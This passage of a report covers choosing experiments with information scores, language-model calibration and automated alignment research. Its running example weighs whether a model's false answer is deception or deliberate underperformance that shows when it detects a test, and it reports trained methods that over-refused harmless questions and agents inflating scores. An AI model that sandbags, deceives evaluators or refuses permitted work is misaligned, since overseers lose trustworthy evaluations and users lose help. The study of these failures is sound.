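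When the researchers asked language models to name only an action, the models' instructions achieved 13.4% of the best possible score. Asking for a target as well raised this to about 25%. When the researchers asked for the exact components and the number of repeats, DeepSeek's instructions scored about 76% and a smaller Qwen model's scored about 57%.

These gains don't mean that the models reasoned better. A fixed rule filled in whatever the instruction left out, for example by removing one, two or four components with two repeats, so every model received the same 13.4%. A more sensible rule would have narrowed the gap. Longer explanations didn't help, even when they discussed the design, because the software read only the name of the action. The information values also come from a simulation, not from real experiments. In a separate set of 60 scenarios, the scores agreed fairly well with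 the judgements of 18 people with research experience (average correlation 0.733).

The two versions of the question about the press statement average about 0.27 bits, but that figure is wrong for both. An agent should therefore specify its experiment fully, including whether the model can tell that it is being tested, before anyone scores it.

### Guarding against a missing explanation

An investigator could reserve some probability for "none of these", but Bayes' rule would then need a likelihood for that option, and nobody knows how probable a false answer is under an unknown explanation. Murphy's agent doesn't reserve any, so the probabilities of the formulas proposed so far always add up to one.

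Suppose the investigator reserves a probability of 0.1 for unlisted explanations instead of naming underperformance. If the investigator assigns each false answer a seemingly neutral likelihood of 0.5 under the reserve, five false answers in a row would shrink the reserve to about 1%. Underperformance, which the reserve was supposed to cover, would still have 18% if it were on the list. With a likelihood of 1, the reserve would grow to 27%. In both cases, the change comes from the likelihood the investigator arbitrarily chose.

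Setting the reserve by judgement and leaving it out of the updating is more defensible. Past cases in which researchers overlooked an explanation could help to set its size. The company must also decide how much of the reserve to count as harmful. If it counts the full 10%, no experimental result can bring a model under its 10% limit for release. If it counts half, the named harmful explanations must together fall below 5% for a release. The reserve doesn't help to choose an experiment, but it keeps repeated neutral questions from driving the estimated risk to zero.

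Checking the fit catches some omissions. It would have caught the model that answered correctly 12 times out of 20, because no explanation on the list predicts a result like that. It would not catch underperformance, which looks the same as ignorance if the investigator asks only the neutral question. Murphy notes that using the median error, as the agent does, limits the influence of outliers but can delay the search for new formulas after a single informative failure. *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification* (2023) proposes scoring experiments partly by how well their results would distinguish between models and so expose a faulty one, but this requires a second model to compare with the first.

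Researchers can also set aside part of the budget for experiments that score poorly under their current list of explanations. This can sacrifice little precision. In the straight-line design with every measurement at one end or the other, moving a fifth of them to the middle raises the variance of the estimated slope by only a quarter and could reveal a curve. But exploring at random can be inefficient, as Murphy's comparison with random experiments suggests, and it may vary the wrong thing, since a thousand rewordings of the neutral question would all still look like tests.

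A better approach is to vary features of the experiment that have stayed the same so far, such as whether it looks like a test or who would benefit from a false answer. An investigator who did this might try the disguised question without having thought of underperformance. If the model answered falsely nine times in ten when the question looked like a test, and correctly eight times in ten when it didn't, none of the three original explanations would fit both results. The investigator would then know that the list was incomplete and would have a clue from the contrast about what to add.

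## Predicting results before running the experiment

The disguised question scored well because the investigator guessed that an underperforming model would answer it correctly 80% of the time. Every information score depends on guesses like this. A person can make these guesses for three questions about a press statement, but an agent comparing hundreds of experiments needs another source for them. Language models are an obvious candidate because their training data include reports of many experiments.

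An agent can describe the experiments to a language model and ask it to pick one. It can instead ask the model for probabilities and calculate the score from them. Developers can also use the score as a reward in training, so that the model learns to pick good experiments without calculating the score.

There is some reason to doubt the probabilities. *SciPredict* (2026) tested how well leading models predict results in the natural sciences without searching the web, and found that the models could not identify which of their predictions were reliable. Human experts could do this, as they were right about 5% of the time on questions they thought only an experiment could settle and about 80% of the time when they thought the result followed from established principles. Someone choosing experiments needs this ability to spot the ones with predictable results.

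### How wrong probabilities distort a score

A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other percentages. Suppose an agent asks a forecasting model for the probabilities in the press-statement example, and the correct probabilities are the ones the investigator first wrote down. Three mistakes would have the following effects.

| Mistake by the forecasting model | Experiment | Correct score | Distorted score |
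|---|---|---|---|
| Prior of 0.98 for ignorance and 0.01 for each of the others | Neutral question | 0.531 bits | 0.049 bits |
| All predictions close to 50% (0.4, 0.6 and 0.6) | Neutral question | 0.531 bits | 0.029 bits |
| Rewording expected to clear up confusion (0.05, 0.95 and 0.05) | Reworded prompt | 0 bits | 0.618 bits |

In the first row, the forecasting model is overconfident about the explanation, so there seems to be almost nothing left to learn. The neutral question also loses all its value to the company. With the probability of deception at 1%, the company would release the model straight away, and even a correct answer would raise that probability only to 8%, still under the 10% limit. In the second row, the forecasting model is too cautious about the results, and the explanations seem to predict nearly the same thing.

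The third mistake is worse because the agent acts on it. Rewording now has the highest score of the three experiments, so the agent runs it first. The false figure then leads the agent to lower the probability of confusion from 0.30 to 0.02 and raise that of deception from 0.20 to 0.28, even though the result is no evidence for either change. If a forecasting model often predicts different results for explanations that actually imply the same result, the agent will keep choosing uninformative experiments.

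### Weighing evidence in biology

In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) looked for such mistakes using published biological results. They built yes-or-no hypotheses from three datasets.

| Data | Typical hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Tahoe-100M, on how drugs change gene activity in cancer cells | This drug raises the activity of this gene in this line of cells |
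| DepMap, on how cancer cells grow after researchers disable a gene | This line of cells needs this gene to grow |
| GWAS Catalog, on links between genetic variants and human traits | This variant shifts this trait in this direction |

Each collection supplied 32,000 hypotheses for training and 2,000 for testing. The researchers withheld the result that tested the hypothesis directly and showed the model up to 16 other results, some closely related and some irrelevant. In one case, the hypothesis was that the cancer drug encorafenib raises the activity of a certain gene in a line of stomach cancer cells. The evidence included lung cells in which the drug had lowered the gene's activity and skin cells in which it had raised it by a similar amount. The model then had to state the probability that the withheld result would support the hypothesis. (It did.)

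Igoe and colleagues graded the answers by Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 if true, 0 if false). Lower is better. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.277 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.288, both slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 0.5. Both models were still fairly good at telling true hypotheses from false ones. Given one of each, Opus 5 gave the true one the higher probability about 75% of the time.

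The main problem was that the models' probabilities were too low overall. This may be partly because half of the hypotheses in the test are true, while in the original data only about 9% of the drug measurements show a significant effect and cells need the disabled gene in about 10% of cases. Low probabilities could therefore be sensible for biology but wrong for this test. Telling the models to start from 50% helped a little but made them worse at ranking the hypotheses.

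Researchers can also correct the probabilities afterwards. They fit two numbers, a and b, to cases with known answers and replace each stated probability p with a corrected one, p′:

logit(p′) = a × logit(p) + b, where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

This correction lowered Opus 5's score to 0.200. But it requires known answers from the same kind of experiment, and a researcher using a new kind of measurement won't have any.

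Igoe and colleagues therefore trained an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on the hypotheses with known answers. The reward was 1 − (p − θ)², where p is the model's stated probability and θ is 1 for a true hypothesis and 0 for a false one. This rule is strictly proper, meaning that the model's expected reward is highest only when it states the probability it believes. The trained model, Ibis0, scored 0.193 when it stated a probability immediately and 0.207 when it reasoned in writing first. A version that outputs a number directly instead of writing text scored 0.177.

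The same data show how strongly each model reacts to a single result. By Bayes' rule, the change in log odds, logit(p), after a result equals the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, P(result | true) / P(result | false). Researchers can therefore calculate the ratio a model implicitly uses by asking for its probability before and after it sees the result. Every model tested overreacted on average. The untrained Qwen3, answering without written reasoning, changed its log odds about eight times as much as the outcomes justified. At that rate, it would treat a likelihood ratio of 1.3 as one of about 8. In a symmetric test between two equally likely explanations, it would then overestimate the expected information as 0.5 bits instead of 0.012. The version of Ibis0 that answers immediately came closest to the correct change in log odds.

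If a model exaggerated every ratio by the same factor, its ranking of experiments would often stay the same, but an agent relying on it would put more resources into experiments than they justify and become certain too early. Errors that differ from ratio to ratio are more likely to change which experiment the agent chooses. On the drug data, Opus 5 gave more weight to broad summaries of a drug's effects across all genes than to specific measurements of the gene in question. Biologists had ranked those summaries near the bottom of the evidence, although Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that flaws in the biologists' ranking may explain part of the disagreement.

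### Choosing biological experiments

Better probabilities are useful only if they lead to better choices. Igoe and colleagues took 512 test hypotheses from each collection and hid the results of 16 possible experiments for each hypothesis. Some policies prompted a model to name the experiment whose result would most change its belief. Others calculated a score for each experiment as follows.

1. Ibis0 estimates the probability q that the experiment will support the hypothesis that it tests directly, such as the drug's effect on the same gene in skin cells.
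2. A second trained model writes one imaginary result that supports this hypothesis and one that does not.
3. Ibis0 states the probability of the target hypothesis after each imaginary result.
4. The score is the present entropy, minus q times the entropy after the supportive result, minus (1 − q) times the entropy after the other.

Suppose the target hypothesis has a probability of 0.5 and q is 0.4. If the probability would rise to 0.8 after a supportive result and fall to 0.3 otherwise, the score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.722 − 0.6 × 0.881, or 0.18 bits. These probabilities are coherent because 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 equals the original 0.5. A language model might instead give 0.9 and 0.6, which average 0.72 under the same weights. No set of likelihoods could produce those two probabilities from a prior of 0.5, but the formula would give them a higher score, 0.23 bits.

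| How the policy chose | Bits gained from the first experiment |
|---|---|
| Calculated score, imaginary results | 0.155 |
| Calculated score, results drawn from the training data | 0.131 |
| Best prompted model | 0.062 |
| Random choice | 0.023 |

Choosing experiments by the calculated scores yielded about 2.5 times as much information as letting the best prompted model choose. Ibis0 did no better than the other models when the researchers prompted it to choose experiments, so its calibration helped only when they used its probabilities in an explicit calculation.

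The advantage was largest for the genetic variants and disabled genes. On the drug data, the best calculated policy tied with the best prompted one. The drug hypotheses were also the hardest to predict, and 88% of the evidence about them was inconclusive, so there may have been little for a better policy to find.

The figure of 2.5 probably makes the calculated scores look better than they are. Igoe and colleagues measured the information from every policy's choices with Ibis0's own probabilities, which favours policies that look for experiments likely to change those probabilities. The version of Ibis0 they used for this also overreacts by a factor of about 2.4. They also counted how many experiments each policy needed to raise the probability of the correct answer to a given level. Calculating scores with imaginary results needed 30–40% fewer than random choice, but only slightly fewer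 than prompting Opus 5. All the experiments had the same cost, unlike real ones.

### Battleship

In some problems, a program can calculate the likelihoods, so a language model doesn't have to estimate them. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of Battleship in which a captain looks for four hidden ships on an eight-by-eight board. The captain may fire up to 40 shots and ask up to 15 yes-or-no questions, which a partner who can see the ships answers. The researchers recorded 126 games between 42 people, then had language models play as captain on the same boards.

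To score a question, a language model translates it into a short program, which runs on many sampled boards that fit everything known so far. If boards with a total probability of p give the answer yes, and the partner answers wrongly with probability ε, the score is

EIG = H(ε + (1 − 2ε)p) − H(ε)

Grand and colleagues set the error rate ε to 0.1, so a question that splits the boards evenly scores 0.531 bits. The neutral question about the press statement has the same score because it also has even odds and a 10% error rate. In the assisted games, the language model proposed up to ten questions and the program picked the one with the highest score.

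| Captain | Bits per question, unaided | Bits per question, with selection |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.351 | |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.242 | 0.469 |
| GPT-4o | 0.296 | 0.476 |
| GPT-5 | 0.470 | 0.499 |

Without selection, 18.5% of Llama-4-Scout's questions and 14.6% of GPT-4o's were uninformative because the answer already followed from the available information. Selection nearly eliminated such questions. GPT-5's (2025) questions were already more informative than people's, so selection could improve them only a little.

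Grand and colleagues scored accuracy from 0 to 1, combining the share of shots that hit with the share of ship squares found. When the program selected only the questions, Llama-4-Scout's score barely rose, from 0.37 to 0.39. When the program also picked the shots and decided when to ask, the score rose to 0.76, compared with 0.72 for GPT-5 playing unaided and 0.62 for people. A program that asked no questions and always fired at the square most likely to contain a ship did about as well as people. The weaker models had failed to use the information they asked for, and an agent that chose good experiments but drew poor conclusions from them would have the same problem.

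### Training a model to choose

BED-LLM, the slow method that Hartmann and colleagues compared with their trained models, has a language model supply both the candidate answers and their probabilities at every turn. Kriz and colleagues found that it took about 40 minutes to play one game of Twenty Questions, compared with 39 seconds for a model they had trained to ask informative questions. It also helped only modestly and in some categories did worse than the unaided model, which can happen when the calculation uses poor probabilities. Hartmann and colleagues also found mixed results, with BED-LLM well ahead in some settings and well behind in others.

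This problem can carry over into training. Hartmann and colleagues calculated the reward from the learning model's own probabilities. The model sampled up to 15 objects that fitted the answers so far, then estimated the answer to the proposed question for each object. Kriz and colleagues instead used a fixed list of 200 animals and took the probability of each answer from a stronger model, GPT-5. Their model solved more games about animals, plants and countries than one trained by Hartmann's method, and a similar number about celebrities. Kriz's model also learned to reason before asking, so better probabilities may explain only part of the difference.

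When the reward is calculated from a list, the model also learns the list's flaws. Kriz and colleagues trained one model on 100 mammals while telling it that the category was animals. "Is it a mammal?" then earned a reward of about zero, because the answer was always yes. On other animals, the model did worse than it had before training. Even on mammals, it did worse than a model trained on a mixture of animals.

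Another approach is to train a model to imitate a program that already makes good choices. Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, wrote a Bayesian program for each of three puzzles: working out hidden logic circuits, recommending a film after asking about a user's preferences, and guessing a word from feedback on its letters. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B to copy the program's questions and, in one version, to also write down the program's beliefs at each turn. That version decoded all the circuits in 93% of cases, compared with none before training, and its average number of word guesses fell from 32 to 3.4.

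The written beliefs mattered most when the answer required further calculation. A model that had copied only the questions recommended the best film in 8.5% of cases, compared with 34.5% for one that also wrote down its beliefs. Giving the first model the program's own questions and answers did not help because, as in Battleship, it could not turn the answers into a decision.

Li and colleagues then trained models on two puzzles and tested them on the third.

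| Puzzle left out of training | Untrained model | Trained on the other two | Trained on this puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits, all decoded | 0% | 0% | 92% |
| Films, best one recommended | 2.2% | 2.8% | 34.5% |
| Words, average guesses needed | 30.6 | 30.0 | 3.4 |

Almost nothing the model learned in training carried over. On the circuits, training on the other puzzles made its questions worse. They fell short of the best available question by 0.54 bits on average, compared with 0.33 for the untrained model.

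Results on MediQ, a simulated medical interview, are more mixed. After training on ordinary Twenty Questions, Hartmann's smaller model improved from 46.7% to 47.6% and the larger one from 54.1% to 54.2%. Kriz and colleagues trained on a version of Twenty Questions about diseases, much closer to the test. Accuracy rose from 90.5% to 94.7% on skin diseases missing from the training list, and from 84.8% to 90.2% in specialties outside the training data. Those gains are four more correct diagnoses out of 95 cases and five more out of 92. Together with Li's results, these findings suggest that the skill can transfer between similar tasks, but they don't suggest that training produces a general ability to choose experiments.

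To test what carries over to new data, Igoe and colleagues trained Ibis0 on two of the biological collections and tested it on the third. It kept between 58% and 86% of the improvement in calibration but almost none of the improvement in telling true hypotheses from false ones. Even the calibration may have transferred only because half of the hypotheses were true in every collection. An agent working in a new field would need to tell true hypotheses from false ones, because choosing between experiments requires knowing which results favour which hypothesis.

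### Questions without an answer key

Each of these tests has a known answer: the withheld measurement for the biological hypotheses, the board in Battleship, the hidden object in Twenty Questions, and the patient's recorded diagnosis in MediQ. Researchers used these answers to discover that the models were miscalibrated, and to correct or train them. Nobody has such an answer for whether a false press statement was a lie, so researchers cannot calculate a Brier score for a model's probability of deception or reward the model for improving its score.

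Researchers can still check a model's predictions of results by comparing many forecasts, such as a 50% chance of a correct answer to the neutral question, with what happens. Jaffe and Sherburn test whether models can predict an experiment's score. But accurate forecasts don't show that the likelihoods behind them are right. The original likelihoods of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9 imply a 50% chance of a correct answer overall, and so would a likelihood of 0.5 under every explanation. The question is expected to provide 0.531 bits of information in the first case and none in the second.

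To measure the likelihoods, researchers would need models that answer falsely for a known reason. They could train one copy without the figure, another to misread the instruction and a third to lie, then ask each the neutral question a hundred times. This would replace the guesses with frequencies, though a model that learned to lie in some other way might respond differently.

An easier precaution is to vary the guesses and see whether the choice of experiment changes. Suppose an ignorant model would guess the correct figure three times in ten instead of once. The neutral question's score then falls from 0.531 to 0.296 bits, far below the 0.547 for asking the model to restate its instructions. But the neutral question's value to the company falls only from 0.30 to 0.20, and it is still the only one of the three experiments that could change the decision. The company can therefore choose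 the neutral question without settling which guess is right.

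## Choosing experiments to raise a measured score

An agent doesn't need likelihoods if its only task is to raise a measured score. It can try a training method, measure the score and keep the method if the score went up. This is optimising rather than finding out which explanation is true, but some safety work takes this form. For example, a company that wants its model to give fewer false answers under pressure can count them, train the model differently and count again.

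### TasteVal

TasteVal compares models with human experts. Jaffe and Sherburn call the model or person under test the Researcher, and the agent that codes and runs the experiments the Coder. The Coder is Claude Opus 4.8 in every run and is not told whether a person or a model is giving the instructions. The Researcher sees each submission's score on validation data, but the final result depends on hidden scores on separate test data. Two monitoring models read the messages between the Researcher and the Coder, and one rejects descriptions that would leave research decisions to the Coder.

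The eight tasks are secret so that no model can train on them, but Jaffe and Sherburn published a similar, unused one. The Researcher has about 5 billion tokens (word fragments) of unfiltered web text in nine languages and must choose 500 million of them. A fixed program trains a small language model on the selection. The score is how well that model predicts clean text, with every language counting equally, although the pool has about a hundred times as much German as Zulu. In the sample exchange, the Researcher first gives every language an equal share and filters nothing. That run is unlikely to score well, but it gives a baseline for measuring what filtering adds.

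Each attempt ends after 40 hours of computing or 120 hours overall, whichever comes first. The 24 experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They were paid to read up on the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, and they could not use AI to design or interpret experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline.

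Two attempts rarely end on the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the final score of the weaker one:

compute multiplier = expert's hours to reach that score / model's hours to reach that score

The multiplier is the expert's hours divided by the model's. All 40 hours count for the weaker attempt, but for the stronger one, only the hours until it first reached the weaker one's final score count. If a model matches the expert's final score after 20 hours and goes on to beat it, its multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If the expert matches the model's final score after 10 hours and goes on to beat it, the multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25. The overall multiplier is the geometric mean over six attempts per task and then over the tasks, so a multiplier of 2 and one of 0.5 cancel out.

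This rule favours whoever ends with the higher score. Suppose an expert reaches their final score after 25 hours, while a model takes 32 hours to reach a slightly higher one. The model's multiplier is 40/32, or 1.25, even though the expert reached nearly the same score seven hours sooner.

The rule also can't rank models that never reach the expert's first score, or show how far a model finishes above the expert's best. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare old models with GPT-4 and the newest ones with Claude Opus 5.0, then convert the results to the expert scale using models that can be measured against both references.

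| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score relative to expert | Experiments proposed per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 | 24 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 | 24 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 | 22 |
| Best expert per task | 1 | 1 | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 (0.31–1.09) | 0.92 | 28 |
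| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 | 44 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 | 85 |

Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose whole interval lies above 1. The intervals are wide because a model's multiplier can differ by orders of magnitude from one task to another, and there are only eight tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend over time more than any single estimate. The leading models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since (interval 1.7 to 5.0 months).

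Growth in final scores has not sped up in the same way. Final scores doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, and Opus 5.5 finished only 14% above the experts. The two measures can diverge because scores tend to flatten late in an attempt. If the expert spends the last 20 hours on tiny gains, a model that is slightly better throughout will pass the expert's final score much earlier than the expert reached it.

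An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary. The experts might have done better with more practice at giving written instructions. The monitor rejected an average of 5.6 of their proposals per attempt, compared with 0.5 for Opus 5.5, and three quarters of those rejections were because the proposals left too much unspecified. Rejections used no computing time, though, and became less frequent as the experts went on.

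### How the models used their experiments

The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than this variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training.

Suppose the score of a training method varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point. If the Researcher runs an old method and an equally good new one once each, the new one will score at least a point higher about 24% of the time. Averaging four runs of each lowers that to 8%, but takes eight runs instead of two.

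Skipping repeat runs probably does little harm on TasteVal. Jaffe and Sherburn reran 24 experiments nine times each and found that even a perfect forecaster would miss the score by about a fifth of the usual change from one experiment to the next. Most changes were therefore much larger than the noise. An agent that skips repeat runs would do worse on a problem where results vary more.

They ran this check as part of a test of whether models can predict scores. Each model read the description of an experiment, along with the earlier experiments in the same attempt and their scores, and predicted the next validation score. The test used 1,173 experiments from four tasks. The error is measured relative to the average change between consecutive scores earlier in the attempt:

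scaled error = |predicted score − actual score| / average change between earlier scores

Using the last score as the prediction gives an error of 0.608, and noise keeps the error from falling below about 0.211. The best models have closed about half of that gap. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of it by late 2030.

More thinking between experiments also seems to help. Opus 5.0 had a multiplier of 0.58 at its lowest reasoning setting and 1.29 at its highest. Jaffe and Sherburn then made it keep working while each experiment ran, until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. In this mode, it often wrote down numerical predictions beforehand, along with conditions for stopping an experiment early. It was 1.38 times as efficient this way as at its highest reasoning setting, but the interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes 1, so there may have been no improvement.

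### Optimisation or taste

A high compute multiplier may reflect skill at optimisation more than research taste. On these tasks, a Researcher can succeed by knowing many published recipes and first trying the ones most likely to work. It never has to find out why a recipe works or notice that it is working on the wrong question.

Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Fable 5.0 search the literature and classify 540 official submissions from 18 models. A submission counted as tuned if it followed an existing recipe, composed if it combined published parts, modified if it changed the structure of a part, and invented if it contained a part not found in the literature. Claude classified none of them as invented, nor any of about 1,600 further experiments, including failed ones, from the most successful attempts. Prime Intellect reported a similar result from a contest in which agents tried to improve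 an optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model during training. The agents differed a lot in which experiments they chose and how they interpreted noisy results, but none produced a fundamentally new method.

The experts invented nothing either. Of their submissions, 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. So the models' lack of invention doesn't show that they have worse taste than people. With only forty hours on one processor, combining known parts well may be more likely to raise the score than inventing something new.

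A better check, which TasteVal lacks, would separate choosing experiments from knowing recipes. Researchers could have Opus 5.5 list ten candidate experiments at every step and then pick one at random, as King's team did with the yeast robot's experiments in 2004. If the multiplier barely fell, most of the advantage would come from the candidates rather than from choosing between them.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested what happens without a visible score. For four of the tasks, they removed the validation data and told the Researcher only that a hidden score existed. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison also disadvantages the models, because the experts had worked with the score visible. In almost every attempt, the models built a substitute test. Opus 5.0 often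 built one from public datasets that resembled what it guessed the hidden data to be. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its own training data, and results on that data often predicted the real score poorly.

That is closer to ordinary research, where researchers must devise their own measure of progress. But there was still a hidden score, and the Researcher knew what kind of task it measured. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that their tasks are easier to check than frontier research, use far less hardware and don't involve choosing a problem. They also note that the models could do better with improved prompting and tools, or if each attempt had the same budget as an expert's.

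### Nine agents and a weak teacher

Wen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 agents train a strong model on a weak model's labels and recover as much of the performance gap as they could. On the main dataset, the task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents working in parallel recovered 0.97 in five more days, for about $18,000.

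The two efforts were far from equal, since the agents worked for a total of 800 hours, could devise their own methods and could check their score as often as they liked. Their result partly held up on new data. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on a mathematics dataset and 0.47 on a coding one, about double the best human-tuned result there. The second method recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made the model worse on code.

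Wen and colleagues explain that it depended on the strong model already making good guesses before training, and the model's guesses about code were poor. They had a similar problem when they tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system. That method estimates which of the weak teacher's labels are wrong, partly by consulting the strong model's initial preferences. On the production data, those preferences were too weak to correct many labels, and the result improved by only half a point, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited the preferences poorly, because they tried only one simple way of eliciting them.

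The agents recovered far more of the gap when the researchers gave each one a different starting direction. They told one to try interpretability tools, for example, and another to reweight the data. Without such directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches, such as training the strong model on its own predictions. According to Anthropic, the undirected team still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the human baseline.

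Agents made more progress with vague directions than with detailed ones. In earlier trials, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, and the agents made much less progress. Many ideas that sounded principled failed in practice, and agents that had committed to them could not change course after the first bad result. Agents also did worse with a fixed workflow. Without one, they would often run a small experiment to test an idea's main assumption before starting a full training run.

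Wen and colleagues doubt that taste matters much if it means only picking directions that end up scoring well, because a varied set of attempts might do as well. This is plausible when an attempt takes few resources and bad ideas quickly get low scores. In their study, each training run took less than two hours.

### Ten alignment failures

In August 2026, a second team tried the approach on more familiar safety problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, one at a time, in open models with two to seven billion parameters. The behaviours included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training).

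Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Every method got about 30 minutes of training on one processor. An agent had to describe its method in a short paper before seeing any result, which kept it from inventing a rationale afterwards. The score combined three to five public benchmarks. For each one, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed:

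gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

They then took the geometric mean across benchmarks. A method that closes 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 5% on another scores √(0.8 × 0.05), or 20%, compared with 42.5% under an ordinary average. A method that fails to improve on one of the benchmarks scores zero.

Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the behaviour. For all ten behaviours, the top method also improved scores on a benchmark that the agents never saw. Chen and colleagues then ran audits with Petri, a tool in which one model invents scenarios to provoke another into misbehaving. The selected methods reduced bad behaviour in almost all of these audits and kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger.

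How well the agents' methods worked on other benchmarks depended heavily on how many benchmarks the agents could see. When a team working on resistance to prompt injection (instructions hidden in the material a model is reading) could see only one benchmark, its best method closed 71% of the gap there, but 2% and −12% on the other two benchmarks used in the main study. Three larger teams that each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark also improved their own score, but on average their winning methods barely changed scores on unseen benchmarks. A method can raise a jailbreak score by refusing more requests of every kind. Some methods that did this answered only 6% of harmless questions, and a separate check had to reject them.

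High scores also brought diminishing returns in the audit, where 1 is safest and 10 is worst. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5 in the audit. A method from the middle of the ranking lowered this to 5.4, and the winning method to 5.7. The small difference between them may be noise, but moving from the middle to the top of the ranking brought no visible gain in the audit. Prompt injection showed a similar pattern, with audit scores of 8.7 for the untrained model, 2.5 for the middle method and 2.1 for the winner. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each behaviour, so they treat the flattening as an open question.

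The checks on side effects were fairly loose. The trained models became worse at following precise instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The study's rules allowed this because the tests were too small to distinguish a drop of that size from chance.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea, and their ideas covered seven of the ten behaviours. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead.

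This is a poor test of judgement because the agents could see a score and try again, while the researchers submitted a description and never learned how it had done. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts. On deception, Anthropic compares the 85% of the gap that the agents closed with 20% for the researchers, but the human figure is an average over six researchers' proposals. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. Chen and colleagues say that this is not a direct comparison. A fairer one would give the researchers the same 150 attempts, or score only the first method each agent proposed.

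They also tested whether human ideas make good starting points. In 30 runs, the agents started with a researcher's idea, which they had to implement faithfully before changing or abandoning it. In another 30, the agents chose their own direction. Both groups reached about the same scores. Human research may still have helped both groups, because every run began with a survey of the published literature. In a single trial on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 29% to 21% when that survey was removed.

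### Why diverse ideas helped in only one of the studies

The two studies seem to disagree about whether diversity helps. Wen's agents did much better when they were assigned different directions, but Chen's agents gained nothing from starting with different human ideas. Chen and colleagues tested this on jailbreaks, using 21 teams of five agents. In seven teams each agent started from a different human idea, in seven all the agents shared one, and in seven they had none. The teams without a human idea scored highest, though the difference was within the margin of error.

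Part of the answer is that the variety didn't last. Chen and colleagues sorted the methods into eight families and measured how evenly the agents used them, in bits of entropy, where an even spread would be 3 bits. Teams with five different ideas started at 1.9 bits and teams with a shared idea at 1.5. The difference vanished within about 20 methods, and all the teams later settled near 0.4 bits, meaning nearly every method came from one family. The jailbreak trial therefore tested the effect of a varied start rather than the lasting variety in Wen's study, where the directed agents stayed spread out for much longer.

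The kind of guidance may explain this. An agent told to use interpretability tools can try many methods and still follow its direction, whereas an agent given one detailed proposal can implement it, find that a colleague's method scores higher, and switch to that method, as Chen's instructions allowed. Wen's own trials with detailed ideas had also gone badly.

The problems also differed. Researchers have worked on sycophancy and jailbreaks for years, and the agents mostly refined what the literature already favoured. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. If the standard approach is close to the best, trying others uses up attempts for little gain. Published methods for the weak-teacher problem had recovered only 0.23 of the gap, so other approaches had more room to improve on them.

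These conclusions are uncertain because Wen and colleagues compared one directed team with one undirected team, and a lucky agent could account for some of the difference. Repeating the jailbreak trial with agents that must stay in their assigned family would show whether lasting variety helps there. Chen and colleagues came closest to this by rejecting any proposal that a judging model rated too predictable. The winning scores were at least as good as before, but in the audits the more surprising method was much safer on power seeking and less safe on sycophancy.

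### How agents exploit the score

If an agent keeps the highest score it has seen, luck will probably have inflated that score. When a method's scores have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will be, on average, about 1.5 points above the method's true mean, and the best of 100 about 2.5 points above.

When the methods really do differ, some of the winner's lead is genuine. Suppose their true scores have a standard deviation of τ, the noise has one of σ, and both follow normal distributions. The share of the winner's lead over the average method that is real, on average, is then

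τ² / (τ² + σ²)

If τ and σ are equal, half of the lead is due to luck. The simplest remedy is to run the winner again and report only the new score.

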